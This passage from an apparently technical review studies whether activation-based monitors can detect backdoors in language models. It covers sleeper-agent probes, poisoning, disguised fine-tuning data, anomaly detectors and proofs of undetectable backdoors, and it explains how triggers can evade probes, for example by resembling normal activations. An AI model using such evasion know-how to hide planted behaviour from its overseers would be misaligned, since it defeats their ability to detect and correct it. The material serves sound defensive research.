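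These results leave open whether 250 documents would compromise a released assistant, because the planted behaviours were simple and Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. Poisoned documents can be a very small share of the training data, which matters for internal monitoring because a trace that appears only when most of the data serves the attacker's purpose is unlikely to reveal someone who contributed only a small part of it.

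### Probes on sleeper agents

The first widely noticed evidence on detection was encouraging. *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, published by Anthropic researchers in April 2024, studied the backdoored models mentioned in the first section. The main one was comparable to Claude 2, the company's leading model in 2023. When a coding question contained the trigger, the model inserted security flaws into the code. It answered coding questions without the trigger, and all non-coding questions, normally.

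The researchers built their probe from a contrast pair, which is two texts that differ only in the answer to one question:

1. They took the question of whether the model is a helpful AI and wrote two versions, one with the answer "no" and one with the answer "yes".
2. They ran both texts through the backdoored model and recorded the activation at the final token in the middle layer.
3. They subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation, which gave the probe's direction.
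4. They ran new prompts through the same model, recorded the activation at the final token before the model began to answer, and scored it by its position along that direction.

The contrast pair contains neither the trigger nor any insecure code, yet the probe separated prompts that would set off the planted behaviour from those that would not, with an AUC of 0.993. The probe was tested against harmless coding questions and against other questions, and 0.993 was the lower of the two scores. Similar contrast pairs, such as one about whether the model was doing something dangerous, also scored above 0.99. The method also worked on the team's other sleeper agents, which differed in base model, training method and planted behaviour.

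Since the method was so simple, the researchers tried to find out whether almost anything would work.

| How they chose the direction | Model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| One contrast pair about being helpful | Backdoored | 0.993 |
| Questions with an obviously true answer | Backdoored | Up to 0.987 |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | Backdoored | 0.953 |
| Questions with an unknown or ambiguous answer | Backdoored | Generally much lower |
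| Contrast pairs | Unmodified Claude 2 | No separation |

The result for unmodified Claude 2 implies that the probe detected something the backdoor training added, not just the trigger's wording, because that model was given the same test prompts, trigger included. The other controls cast some doubt on the idea that the probe measures danger. A question about a plain fact worked almost as well as one about harmful intentions, and one of the random directions came close.

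A rough calculation shows how unusual that is. In 4,096 dimensions, the best-aligned of 1,000 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.05 with any given direction. If a good probe detects a property with an AUC of 0.98, then by the cosine rule this random direction would have an AUC of only about 0.54. The comparison is loose because real activations are not spread evenly in all directions, but an AUC of 0.953 suggests that the backdoor had a very large effect on the activations.

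The researchers found that, nearly halfway through the network, activations for coding questions appeared to vary most along a direction that tracked whether the prompt would set off the planted behaviour. Adding the trigger to non-coding questions hardly moved their activations in that direction. The model therefore seemed to represent whether it was about to produce the planted behaviour, as well as whether the trigger was present.

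### The same model for fitting and testing

The researchers tested each of these probes on the same backdoored model it came from, so the study does not show that a monitor fitted earlier would have caught the sleeper agents. Testing that would require taking a direction from clean Claude 2 and applying it to the backdoored version. The control in the table used clean Claude 2 for both steps, so it does not test this either.

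A developer could work around the problem by building a new contrast-pair probe after every update, which takes only two short texts. But a probe built this way has no threshold. The developer could set one using ordinary prompts, but would have no triggering prompts to test whether the probe catches anything, or even whether harmful behaviour lies in the expected direction.

The Anthropic researchers themselves suspected a more basic problem, that the signal was so strong partly because of how they had inserted the backdoor. This is plausible, since training a model to behave in opposite ways depending on one cue rewards it for developing a clear internal switch. A model that became deceptive during ordinary training might not have a comparable switch.

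Later results on other backdoored models were much weaker. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, repeated the method with 50 yes/no questions on six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model several backdoors in separate training runs. The average AUC ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 across the models, and individual results from 0.11 to 0.85.

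An AUC of 0.11 means that the probe separated the two groups well but ranked them in reverse. The likely reason is that the model withheld its help until the prompt contained a password, so the "triggered" behaviour was the normal one. But this explanation does not apply to a probe for unsafe advice that scored 0.16 on one model. A defender without any triggering prompts could not tell which group a high score indicated.

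Mahmoud and colleagues also took the direction from a model with one backdoor and applied it unchanged to versions of that model with other backdoors. Average AUC ranged from 0.53 to 0.74, and in four of the six models the transferred direction worked better than one that apparently came from the tested version itself. This comes closer to testing a frozen probe, and the results are poor. The backdoors were trained briefly using small adapters, so they may have changed the activations less than Anthropic's training did. Contrast-pair probes also did worse on a model that researchers had poisoned through human feedback, as a later section describes.

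### Whether different backdoors share features

If different backdoors used the same internal parts of a model, a developer could use known backdoors to learn how to detect unknown ones. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for such shared parts with sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into features from a learned dictionary.

Researchers ran the same triggered prompts through the original Qwen3-8B and a backdoored version, then listed the ten features whose activity had changed most. They did this for three backdoors and kept every feature that appeared on at least two of the lists. Five of the dictionary's roughly 65,000 features did, whereas random lists of ten would almost never overlap.

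To check that the features mattered, the researchers suppressed each one while the model processed triggered prompts. For two of the five features, the table shows how much this reduced each backdoor's success rate. The researchers used the first three backdoors in the table to find the features.

| Planted behaviour | Suppressing feature 25828 | Suppressing feature 33881 |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 89% | 98% |
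| Producing a fixed phrase | 97% | 8% |
| Withholding help without a password | 0% | 0% |
| Refusing harmless requests | 100% | 44% |
| Giving unsafe advice in one context | 81% | 79% |
| Mislabelling sentiment, planted by fine-tuning | 0% | 96% |
| Mislabelling sentiment, planted by weight editing | 5% | 42% |

The zeros in the password row are expected because the trigger there restores normal behaviour, leaving nothing harmful to suppress. In the other rows, the features contribute to several unrelated backdoors. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on poisoned data while blocking the shared features. The backdoor for harmful requests then succeeded 3% of the time, compared with 95% without blocking.

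However, no single feature works everywhere, so "a shared mechanism" is too strong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the backdoored models with the original, not with a version fine-tuned the same way on harmless data, so some of the five features may respond to fine-tuning in general.

Amplifying the features on prompts without a trigger gives further evidence, but some of these tests were easy to pass. One feature made the model mislabel sentiment on 89% of clean prompts. The much cruder contrast-pair direction did so on 100%, probably because almost any strong change to the activations can flip a choice between two labels.

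The shared structure is still of limited use for detection. A ten-feature classifier trained only on the harmful-request backdoor had an average AUC between 0.60 and 0.81 across the six models. If the scores followed bell curves, an AUC of 0.81 would mean catching about 14% of triggered prompts at a 1% false-positive rate.

One kind of backdoor, which Mahmoud and colleagues call an inductive backdoor, did not have the shared structure. In this kind, the model learns a general association from its training examples and applies it to unrelated questions. The five features did not reliably affect it. Only two other features did, and both were specific to the subject of the association.

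### A trigger signal that ordinary probes miss

Detection studies so far have used backdoors planted by fine-tuning or editing a finished model. The Gaperon models are closer to what a data contributor might achieve. Their developers planted harmless triggers in the pretraining data, and these triggers make the models switch from English to French or German.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tested whether the triggers use separate parts of the model or the parts it already uses for French and German. They examined attention heads, the components that move information between token positions, in Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They replaced each head's output with its average output on triggered text and measured how much more likely the foreign language became. They then repeated the test with ordinary French or German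 text instead of triggered text.

For each language, three to six of the ten most important heads were the same in both tests (a Jaccard index of 0.18 to 0.43, compared with less than 0.01 expected by chance). Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers take over existing language components, and warn that detectors looking for abnormal activity may miss them.

Part of the overlap arises because both experiments measured how likely the model was to continue in French or German. Heads that help produce those languages should therefore appear on both lists, however the signal reaches them. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the three clearest shared heads for French are all in the last five of its 32 layers.

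Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the signal for French through the earlier layers of the same model. They trained a probe at each layer to tell French from English. On natural French text, the probes detected French at every layer. On English text followed by the trigger, the probes indicated English through most of the middle and later layers and switched to French only at the very end, although the model was about to write French.

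The signal was still present at every layer. When Kulumba and colleagues replaced the activation at the last token position, at any layer, with one from a run in which they had destroyed the trigger, the switch to French almost disappeared. About 62% of the trigger's effect on the output came from the last layer, which turned the signal into a preference for French words.

In experiments by Kulumba and colleagues, probes that recognised natural French failed to detect a trigger signal that caused the model to write French, so an ordinary score from such a probe cannot rule out a trigger. A probe's score does not change when activations move perpendicular to its weights, although later layers can still use that movement. Kulumba and colleagues describe the trigger signal as perpendicular to the model's natural direction for French, but their own measurements weaken this claim. In layers 16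 to 29, where the signal was best hidden, different pairs of French and English sentences gave inconsistent directions, so there was no stable direction for the signal to be perpendicular to.

The evidence comes from one model and one harmless behaviour. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also work through existing components. If they do, a monitor near the last layer might detect the harmful behaviour just before it begins, even if the trigger is unknown. That monitor would leave less time to intervene than one in the middle of the network, and would add less to what an output filter can detect.

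### Narrow fine-tuning shows on unrelated text

Some fine-tuned models can be recognised even from prompts unrelated to their training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* averages the difference between the activations of an original model and its fine-tuned version over the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts, then translates that average into tokens. For a model trained on false claims about baking, these tokens included words such as "culinary".

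The researchers tested 33 models built for research, including some with false beliefs and some trained on bad medical or financial advice. They gave a language-model agent the tokens and the text that each fine-tuned model produced when they added the average difference to its activations. After at most five exchanges with the models, the agent identified the general purpose of the training in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models succeeded in 39% of cases, even with 50 exchanges.

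The trace remained readable when the researchers used the base model from before chat training as the reference, instead of the version from just before the fine-tuning. That would help someone who suspects a model supplier and knows which public model the supplier started from.

The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can improve its predictions by always making baking-related words more likely. The researchers tested this by replacing the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference with the original model's values. All three models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

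Adding one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents made the trace much weaker, and with equal numbers of each, no agent could reliably identify the subject. Diluting the data also made the smallest Llama model learn the false facts less well, but this effect was much smaller in the other two models. Broad training of the kind that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

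This makes the method poorly suited to finding a contributor's backdoor. Souly and colleagues' largest models were trained on about 620,000 clean tokens for every poisoned one, whereas mixing in one ordinary document per fine-tuning document was enough to make the agents fail. There is also no reason to expect a backdoor to affect how the model processes random web text that lacks the trigger. The method suits cases where a fine-tuning customer's whole dataset has one theme, although the company can also read that dataset.

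### When the fine-tuning data hides its purpose

Reading the dataset helps only if the harmful content is recognisable. A customer can disguise it so that text filters fail to detect it, but the model still learns to answer harmful requests in the same disguise. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra, Mahfoud et al., 2025) introduces CIFR, a benchmark for comparing defences against such customers. It contains versions of Llama 3.1 70B, some fine-tuned for ordinary purposes and others on disguised harmful data.

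The four monitors tested were OpenAI's moderation filter, which reads text; a separate Claude model prompted to watch for harmful and disguised requests; the fine-tuned model itself, given similar instructions; and a linear probe on the fine-tuned model's activations at the final token of the input.

| Monitor | Accuracy on versions with ordinary training | Accuracy on disguised harmful requests |
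|---|---|---|
| Moderation filter | 66–100% | 0–0.2% |
| Separate Claude model | 83–100% | 46–100% |
| Fine-tuned model itself | 86–100% | 87–100% |
| Probe | 99.6–100% | 97–100% |

Each range covers seven test sets. The prompts for versions with ordinary training included both normal and openly harmful requests. Three of the disguises were new to the probe, and it caught 96.8%, 99.3% and 99.5% of requests that used them.

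The probe's training data explains much of this success. Youstra and colleagues trained a single probe on pooled activations from eight fine-tuned versions, four ordinary and four harmful, then applied it without refitting to versions not used in training. A probe trained only on undisguised text did clearly worse, but adding text with one kind of disguise to the training data closed most of the gap.

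Unlike Anthropic's sleeper-agent study, this experiment tests a monitor fitted before the attack. It also suggests a way to avoid some of the losses Duan found. A probe trained on one version of a model may use a signal that the next update removes, but if it is trained on several fine-tuned versions, it has to rely on signals they share.

But the benchmark cannot show exactly which signal the probe uses, because every disguised prompt in it is harmful. A probe could score perfectly on these prompts by detecting unusual text, or by detecting that the model has learned to handle such text. A company might be happy to flag customers who use disguised text even if their requests are harmless, but the lack of harmless disguised prompts weakens the evidence for Youstra and colleagues' suggestion that the probe recognises harm in any form.

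The same doubt applies to their finding that harmfulness can be read from many directions. They fitted a probe, removed its direction from the activations, fitted another to what was left, and repeated this 500 times. The first 100 or so directions each separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, and performance fell to chance only around the 300th. If the harmful and harmless prompts also differ in wording and in training, many directions would distinguish them.

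Some of these directions affect harmful behaviour. When the researchers added them to the model's activations, the model complied with a request for help with hacking, while its answer to a harmless question about security hardly changed. They published only a few such examples and did not test the probe against customers who know about it and choose their data to evade it.

### Which traces belong to the behaviour

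A model with a backdoor must distinguish inputs that contain the trigger from those that don't, and that distinction must carry through to its output. Its activations therefore differ between the two kinds of input, whoever planted the backdoor. Kulumba and colleagues found this difference by replacing activations, even where their probes did not detect it. But the backdoor behaviour does not determine the difference's size, its direction or the layer at which a probe can read it most easily, and these may depend on the training.

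Planting the same behaviour by different methods is one way to separate the two. Mahmoud and colleagues did this for mislabelled sentiment in Qwen3-8B. The best single feature detected triggered prompts with an AUC of 0.85 when they planted the behaviour by fine-tuning, but only 0.52, close to chance, when they edited the weights. This is only one behaviour in one model, but it suggests that fine-tuning accounts for much of the shared features.

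*AuditBench* (Conmy, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) gives indirect support from a larger collection of test models. An automated investigator used various tools to examine 56 models built with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. The investigator's success depended heavily on how the models were trained. Those trained on synthetic documents were easier to investigate than those trained on demonstrations of the behaviour, and better training against confessing made the task harder still. The most effective tools generated varied prompts for the model, so the result is not specifically about activations.

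Clean controls help separate the effects of poison from those of fine-tuning in general. Hughes and colleagues made about 800 backdoored models and trained matching versions on the same data without the poisoned examples. The attacks had side effects: some backdoored models had markedly different scores on a truthfulness test, and many were easier to jailbreak even without the trigger.

Such side effects could still alert an auditor who has no clean model for comparison. However, the poisoned share of the data was far higher than in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, so a contributor's attack might not produce them. Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals, so a model that is easy to jailbreak is suspicious but not necessarily poisoned.

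The readable themes in narrowly fine-tuned models seem to come mostly from how researchers make them. Diluting the training data removed most of the trace, while two of the three models kept most of what they had learned. The size of the signal in Anthropic's sleeper agents probably also comes from how researchers made them, although nobody has tested this by planting the same behaviour in Claude 2 another way. A detector that has worked only on models trained one way may be detecting the training method.

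## Why normal-looking activations do not show that a model is clean

A backdoored model behaves normally until an input contains the trigger, so its activations on ordinary inputs should look like a clean model's. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a backdoor and, if it does, a 1% chance that the test inputs include the trigger. A detector that catches 90% of triggered inputs and never raises a false alarm would have only a 0.9% chance of exposing the backdoor if there is one. If the detector flags nothing, the probability of a backdoor falls from 10% to 9.9%.

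Detection is harder when an input contains the trigger but still produces activations that look normal. How often this happens depends on the detector's definition of normal.

### Three definitions of normal

The most common definition is closeness to the mean of the trusted activations. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation x lies from that mean, μ, relative to the usual scatter:

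distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the trusted activations. If the numbers in an activation vary independently, this amounts to counting the standard deviations between x and μ for each number, squaring the counts, adding them up and taking the square root.

Another definition looks only at the main axis of variation, the direction v (a vector of length 1) along which a set of activations varies most. An activation is normal if it has a low outlier score:

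score = ((x − μ)·v)²

A probe gives a third definition, on which an activation is normal if w·x + b is below the threshold.

These definitions can give different results for the same activation. In the two-number example, suppose the trusted activations average (1, 2), with a standard deviation of 2 in the first number and 0.5 in the second. The main axis then runs along the first number. Both anomaly detectors flag anything more than 3 standard deviations from the average, and the probe, with w = (3, 4) and b = −23.5, flags any activation that scores above 0.

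| Activation | Mahalanobis distance | Standard deviations along the main axis | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | 4.0, flagged | 0, normal | −4.5, normal |
| (5, 2.5) | 2.2, normal | 2.0, normal | 1.5, flagged |
| (−7, 2) | 4.0, flagged | 4.0, flagged | −36.5, normal |

In a real model, the Mahalanobis distance can miss a large shift along one direction because it covers every direction, the same property that may make it look like the safest choice. If an activation has 4,096 independent numbers that follow bell curves, the squared distance of a normal activation averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91. A trigger that moves activations by 10 standard deviations along a single direction adds only 100 to the average squared distance, which is about the size of the ordinary variation. The detector would have an AUC of about 0.78 and catch 12% of triggered inputs at a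 1% false-positive rate, whereas a probe along the right direction would separate the two groups almost perfectly. Real activations don't fit these assumptions exactly, so the figures are only illustrative, but they show how much harder detection can be without examples of the planted behaviour.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) popularized the main-axis test in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, where they used it to remove poisoned images from training sets. They assumed that the attacker contributes training data. In CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes, an attacker with 250 poisoned images could make a network misclassify about 90% of the test images that contained the trigger.

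The defence has four steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each class, record the network's activations on all the training images with that label, at a layer near the end.
3. Find the mean and main axis of these activations, and compute every image's outlier score.
4. Remove the images with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest.

This often removed all the poisoned images. The new network misclassified triggered images at a rate within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The same calculation failed on the raw pixels. Tran and colleagues suggest that training amplifies the trigger's signal because the trigger predicts the label well.

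They also proved when the method must work. Let ε be the poisoned share of a class, let δ be the distance between the average clean and average poisoned activation, and suppose that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. The main axis separates the groups if

δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε

Clean and poisoned examples count as separated here if some cut-off has less than a share ε of the clean examples above it and less than a share ε of the poisoned examples below it, where ε is the poisoned share of the data. The centres of the two groups must be about 11σ apart when 5% of the data is poisoned, and 77σ apart when 0.1% is. The required distance grows as poisoning becomes rarer because a small group whose centre is δ away adds only about εδ² to the total variance along the line between the centres, so it must lie very far out before that line becomes the main axis.

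Souly and colleagues poisoned 0.00016% of the training data for the largest model they tested. At that share, the guarantee would require a distance of about 1,900σ. The method might still work at smaller distances, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. However, the guarantee is of little use against someone who contributes a tiny part of a large dataset.

Later studies of image models found that clean and poisoned activations do not always separate. *FLARE* (2024) plots the activations of 2,000 clean and poisoned training images at several depths. For one standard attack, the two groups were separate in early and middle layers but mixed in deeper ones, and for another they were mixed in most layers. A detector that reads one late layer, as the original method did, could miss both attacks.

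### From a planted behaviour to an alarm

The separability assumption can seem obvious, because a model cannot behave differently without computing something different. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. A backdoored model responds differently when the trigger is present.
2. The difference passes through the activations.
3. The difference appears there as a departure from normal activations.
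4. The detector's measure captures that departure.

The model must respond differently, since otherwise it would have no backdoor. The difference must also pass through the activations, because the later layers of a transformer have nothing else to work with. Let H stand for the activations at one layer, at all token positions together. The rest of the model computes the output from H alone:

output = g(H)

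If a prompt produced the same H with and without the trigger, the output would also be the same. The outputs differ, so H must differ at every layer. The difference can be at a token position that the detector doesn't read, although by the last layer it must have reached the position from which the model predicts the next token.

However, this reasoning applies to any two prompts with different answers. A question about Paris and a question about Rome also produce different activations, and both are normal. The argument proves only that adding the trigger changes a prompt's activations. The changed activations may still resemble those of a different, normal prompt.

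For example, suppose half the prompts in the trusted set are factual questions, with activations around (1, 2), and half are requests for a villain's lines in a story, with activations around (9, 2). A trigger moves the activation for a factual question from (1, 2) to (9, 2), and the model answers like the villain. The new activation is only about one standard deviation from the overall mean and lies in the middle of a normal group. It is unusual only because the prompt is a factual question, and the detector does not read the prompt.

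Leaving the stories out of the trusted set would make (9, 2) stand out, but the detector would also flag every legitimate request for fiction. Broadening the trusted set reduces false alarms but gives a planted behaviour more normal activations to resemble. The language-switching triggers that Lasnier and colleagues studied may be a real example of this resemblance, since they partly use the same components as ordinary French and German.

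In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) similarly argue that without assumptions about the training data or the attack, a defender cannot distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature. When they added a tennis ball to pictures of other things, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection labelled the pictures "tennis ball". The ball worked like a trigger even though nobody had tampered with the training data.

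Whether a computation looks abnormal can depend on how it is carried out, even when the behaviour is identical. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives an example using formulas built from AND and OR gates, and a detector that checks whether any gate receives an unusual combination of inputs. It constructs a modified formula whose output differs from the original's on exactly one input. When the inputs are random, every gate in the modified formula receives each possible combination at least one time in eight, so the detector finds nothing unusual on the triggering input. If someone rewrites the modified formula in an equivalent form, part of it takes a value on that input that it takes on only one in 2ⁿ⁻¹ random inputs, where n is the number of input variables. For 30 variables, that is about one in 540 million.

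A detector can also miss a real departure from normal activations. The departure may be perpendicular to a probe's weights or to the main axis, it may occur at a layer the detector does not read, or variation in thousands of other directions may mask it.

### Missed behaviour that nobody tried to hide

These failures happen in practice, even without an attacker trying to cause them. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer questions correctly when the prompt named certain characters and to apply a faulty rule when it named others. The trusted set was easy questions with names from the first group. The detectors had to distinguish the two groups on hard questions with new names.

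The researchers tried many detectors, including the Mahalanobis distance, comparisons with the nearest trusted examples and sparse-autoencoder features. The table shows the average AUC across detectors and the best single result for four of the ten tasks.

| Task | Mistral average | Mistral best | Llama average | Llama best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
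| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

The best results are better than a defender should expect, because a defender without examples of the planted behaviour could not tell which detector and layer to choose. The population task is unusual, because the proportion of questions with the answer "true" differed drastically between the easy and hard questions. The failure on the sentiment task is more convincing, because the average detector did no better than guessing even though the models had clearly learned to behave differently for the two groups.

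Using several detectors would not have helped much. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's AUC correlated at 0.97 with that of a nearest-neighbour detector and at 0.99 with that of a detector based on autoencoder features. If one misses a behaviour, the others probably will too, so a normal result from all three is little better evidence that an input is normal than the same result from one.

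Johnston and colleagues also tried a probe modelled on those that had worked very well on Anthropic's sleeper agents. Its average AUC on Mistral was only 0.64. The Mahalanobis detector had done better on most tasks in an earlier version of their test, which used one name in each group, probably because it could detect the name.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, found a similar contrast in Gemma 2 2B when they compared a backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase with one whose trigger the model must infer from the prompt's meaning. TED, the other detector in the table, also reads activations but analyses them more elaborately.

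| Backdoor | Mahalanobis AUC | TED AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase, after 1,024 training examples | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Fixed phrase, after 4,096 training examples | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Inferred from meaning, after 16,384 training examples | 0.55 | 0.76 |

The model in the last row showed the planted behaviour on 97% of triggered prompts, so insufficient training does not explain the low score there. TED's better result implies that the activations contained a usable sign of the backdoor that the Mahalanobis distance missed. Fixed phrases are the easiest triggers for researchers to build, so tests that use only fixed phrases probably overstate how well detectors work.

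### Who can defeat the detectors

In published work, researchers have also trained language models with planted behaviour that activation-based detectors miss. This required control over the training procedure as well as the data. Of the three kinds of attacker in the previous section, only a model supplier could have done it, because fine-tuning customers and data contributors do not choose the training objective.

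Khaddaj and colleagues report that attackers who knew what kind of defence they faced have broken the separability assumption in image classifiers by altering only training examples. Nobody seems to have shown the same for a large language model, but that may be because researchers have studied the question less there.

An attacker who evades one detector may not evade others. Keenan and colleagues tested four activation-based detectors on a language model they had trained to evade such methods. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUC of 0.66, but TED still reached 0.91. A defender might therefore catch an attacker who prepared for a different detector, but a supplier who can run the published detectors before releasing the model is well placed to prepare for the one the defender uses.

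### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Experiments cannot rule out that a better detector would catch all these backdoors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that for some models no practical detector can detect the backdoor. They study a malicious company that trains a classifier for a client and keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can change any input slightly so that the classifier gives a different answer.

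The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The result has two versions, which differ in what the client can inspect.

- A client with black-box access can only submit inputs and read outputs. If one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, then every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart that such a client cannot detect. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.
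- A client with white-box access also has the weights, the architecture and the training data. Here the proofs cover two kinds of simple network with one hidden layer. They assume that certain problems are hard, either problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) or the problem of finding a planted pattern in random data.

The white-box result applies directly to internal monitors. It rules out any efficient method of distinguishing backdoored models from clean ones, so no efficient test can run a model on trusted inputs, examine its activations and flag backdoored models more often than clean ones. This covers the Mahalanobis distance, spectral signatures and any efficient method invented later.

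The theorem applies to tests of a model, but not to tests of a triggered input. In the white-box case, someone who sees a single triggered input can work out how to trigger the backdoor on any other. The networks are also far simpler than a transformer, with a hidden layer of random weights that training never changes. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, and they leave open whether such a backdoor would survive if the client trained the network further.

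### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

An internal monitor in deployment has an easier task, because it receives the triggered input and only has to recognise it. Christiano and colleagues studied this task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses the kind of input that the model will receive and an original function f, which answers yes or no.
2. Chance selects one input as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger and disagrees with f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
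4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must say which.

The defender can inspect the whole function, including its internal workings. The trigger must be chosen at random. If attackers could choose it, they could start from a function with an exception at one input and move the exception to another input, and the defender could not tell which function was the original.

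For a defender with unlimited computing time, the answer depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions from which the attacker chooses. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers, so it measures how flexible the class is. For large VC dimensions, the best achievable chance of winning is

1 − c·VC·ε, or 1/2 if that is larger

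where c stays between fixed limits. If we take c as 1, a VC dimension of a million and a backdoor that affects one input in a billion, the defender fails about 0.1% of the time. If the backdoor affects one input in 100,000, the defender can do no better than guess in the worst case.

Rarer backdoors are easier to defend against. The defence draws random inputs, records the suspect function's answers, learns a new function from them and checks whether the two functions agree on the input being tested. If the backdoor is rare, the random inputs almost never include one whose answer was altered, so the new function resembles the original function before the backdoor was added. A network with billions of weights can have a VC dimension in the billions or higher, and the defence's guarantee would then cover only extremely rare triggers.

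Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defender can protect any class of functions that is efficiently learnable from examples, but not the class of all logical circuits of reasonable size. The second result assumes that one-way functions exist and that programs can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two scrambled programs with the same behaviour. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so under these assumptions no efficient detector can recognise every trigger in every network.

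Good detectors can still exist for narrower classes of functions, and one of the paper's examples resembles an internal monitor. A decision tree applies a series of yes/no tests to an input until it reaches an endpoint, called a leaf. If inputs are random, a leaf 20 tests deep receives about one input in a million, so a tree with 1,000 leaves sends at most 0.1% of inputs that deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must involve a deep leaf in either the original tree or the altered one. The original is unlikely to send a random trigger that deep, so the defender only has to check how deep the current input goes. This works because a decision tree, unlike the formula described earlier, cannot produce a rare exception using only common steps.

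### What carries over to a data contributor

Both groups gave their attackers powers that a data contributor lacks. In the white-box result of Goldwasser and colleagues, the company follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data but tampers with the random numbers. In the game studied by Christiano and colleagues, the attacker writes the function directly. Goldwasser and colleagues expected, based on spectral signatures, that backdoors planted by poisoning would "likely fail to be undetectable", although the later attacks on image classifiers weaken that expectation.

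Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that part of the cryptographic threat does not extend to contributors. The proof covers attackers who can convey the trigger rule only through labels, that is, through which training examples receive the planted response. If such an attack succeeds, the model has learned from examples to tell triggering inputs from others, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard to learn this way. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that also recognises the trigger.

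Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with the proof. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard.

Kaneko cautions that the theorem is about reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. Reconstruction requires labelled examples of triggering inputs, which defenders usually lack. The theorem also does not cover contributors who tailor the training inputs themselves to the secret rule. A rule that is easy to learn from examples may still produce ordinary-looking activations, so the result does not restore the separability assumption.

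*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves another theorem, which does apply to contributors. The attacker replaces part of the training data, and the developer trains normally. The detector must work for every possible kind of clean data and every kind of poison that is sufficiently different from it. If the number of possible examples is infinite, then for any detector, some attack reduces it to guessing, even if the detector has the whole training set and an exact description of clean data.

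If the number of possible examples is finite, the training set must grow roughly with its square root. Greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades allow 256⁷⁸⁴ possibilities, so the required number of training images has more than 900 digits. But the theorem applies to detectors that must work on arbitrary data, and real images and texts are highly structured. Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector must make assumptions about the attack, and note that detectors that do so have succeeded in particular settings. They also criticise most papers on defences for reporting results only on backdoored models, which leaves the false-alarm rate on clean models unknown.

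### Attackers who fall short of the worst case

Few attackers may come close to these limits. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce a backdoor like the one in their impossibility proof. A data contributor cannot choose which layers or directions the model uses for the planted behaviour, and may not know what detector the developer runs. Training may even make a backdoor easier to detect. It amplified the trigger's signal in the image classifiers of Tran and colleagues, and in the Gemma model with a fixed phrase, detection became easier as the model learned the backdoor better.

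This is a good reason to run activation-based detectors, which take little compute and will probably catch some crude attacks, but a weaker reason to trust a model that passes. The detectors also missed the sentiment behaviour and the backdoor triggered by meaning, though nobody had designed either one to evade them. How well a detector works seems to depend at least as much on the kind of behaviour as on the attacker's skill, and a developer looking for an unknown backdoor doesn't know either.

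Christiano and colleagues also point out that trained networks can be hard to understand even when no one has scrambled them on purpose. However, a developer who trained the model has information that the defender in their game lacks, including the training data, and this may be enough to find a trigger hidden in the finished model. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that for certain kinds of task, a defender can even weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it.

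## Checks that use weights, trusted examples or the training data

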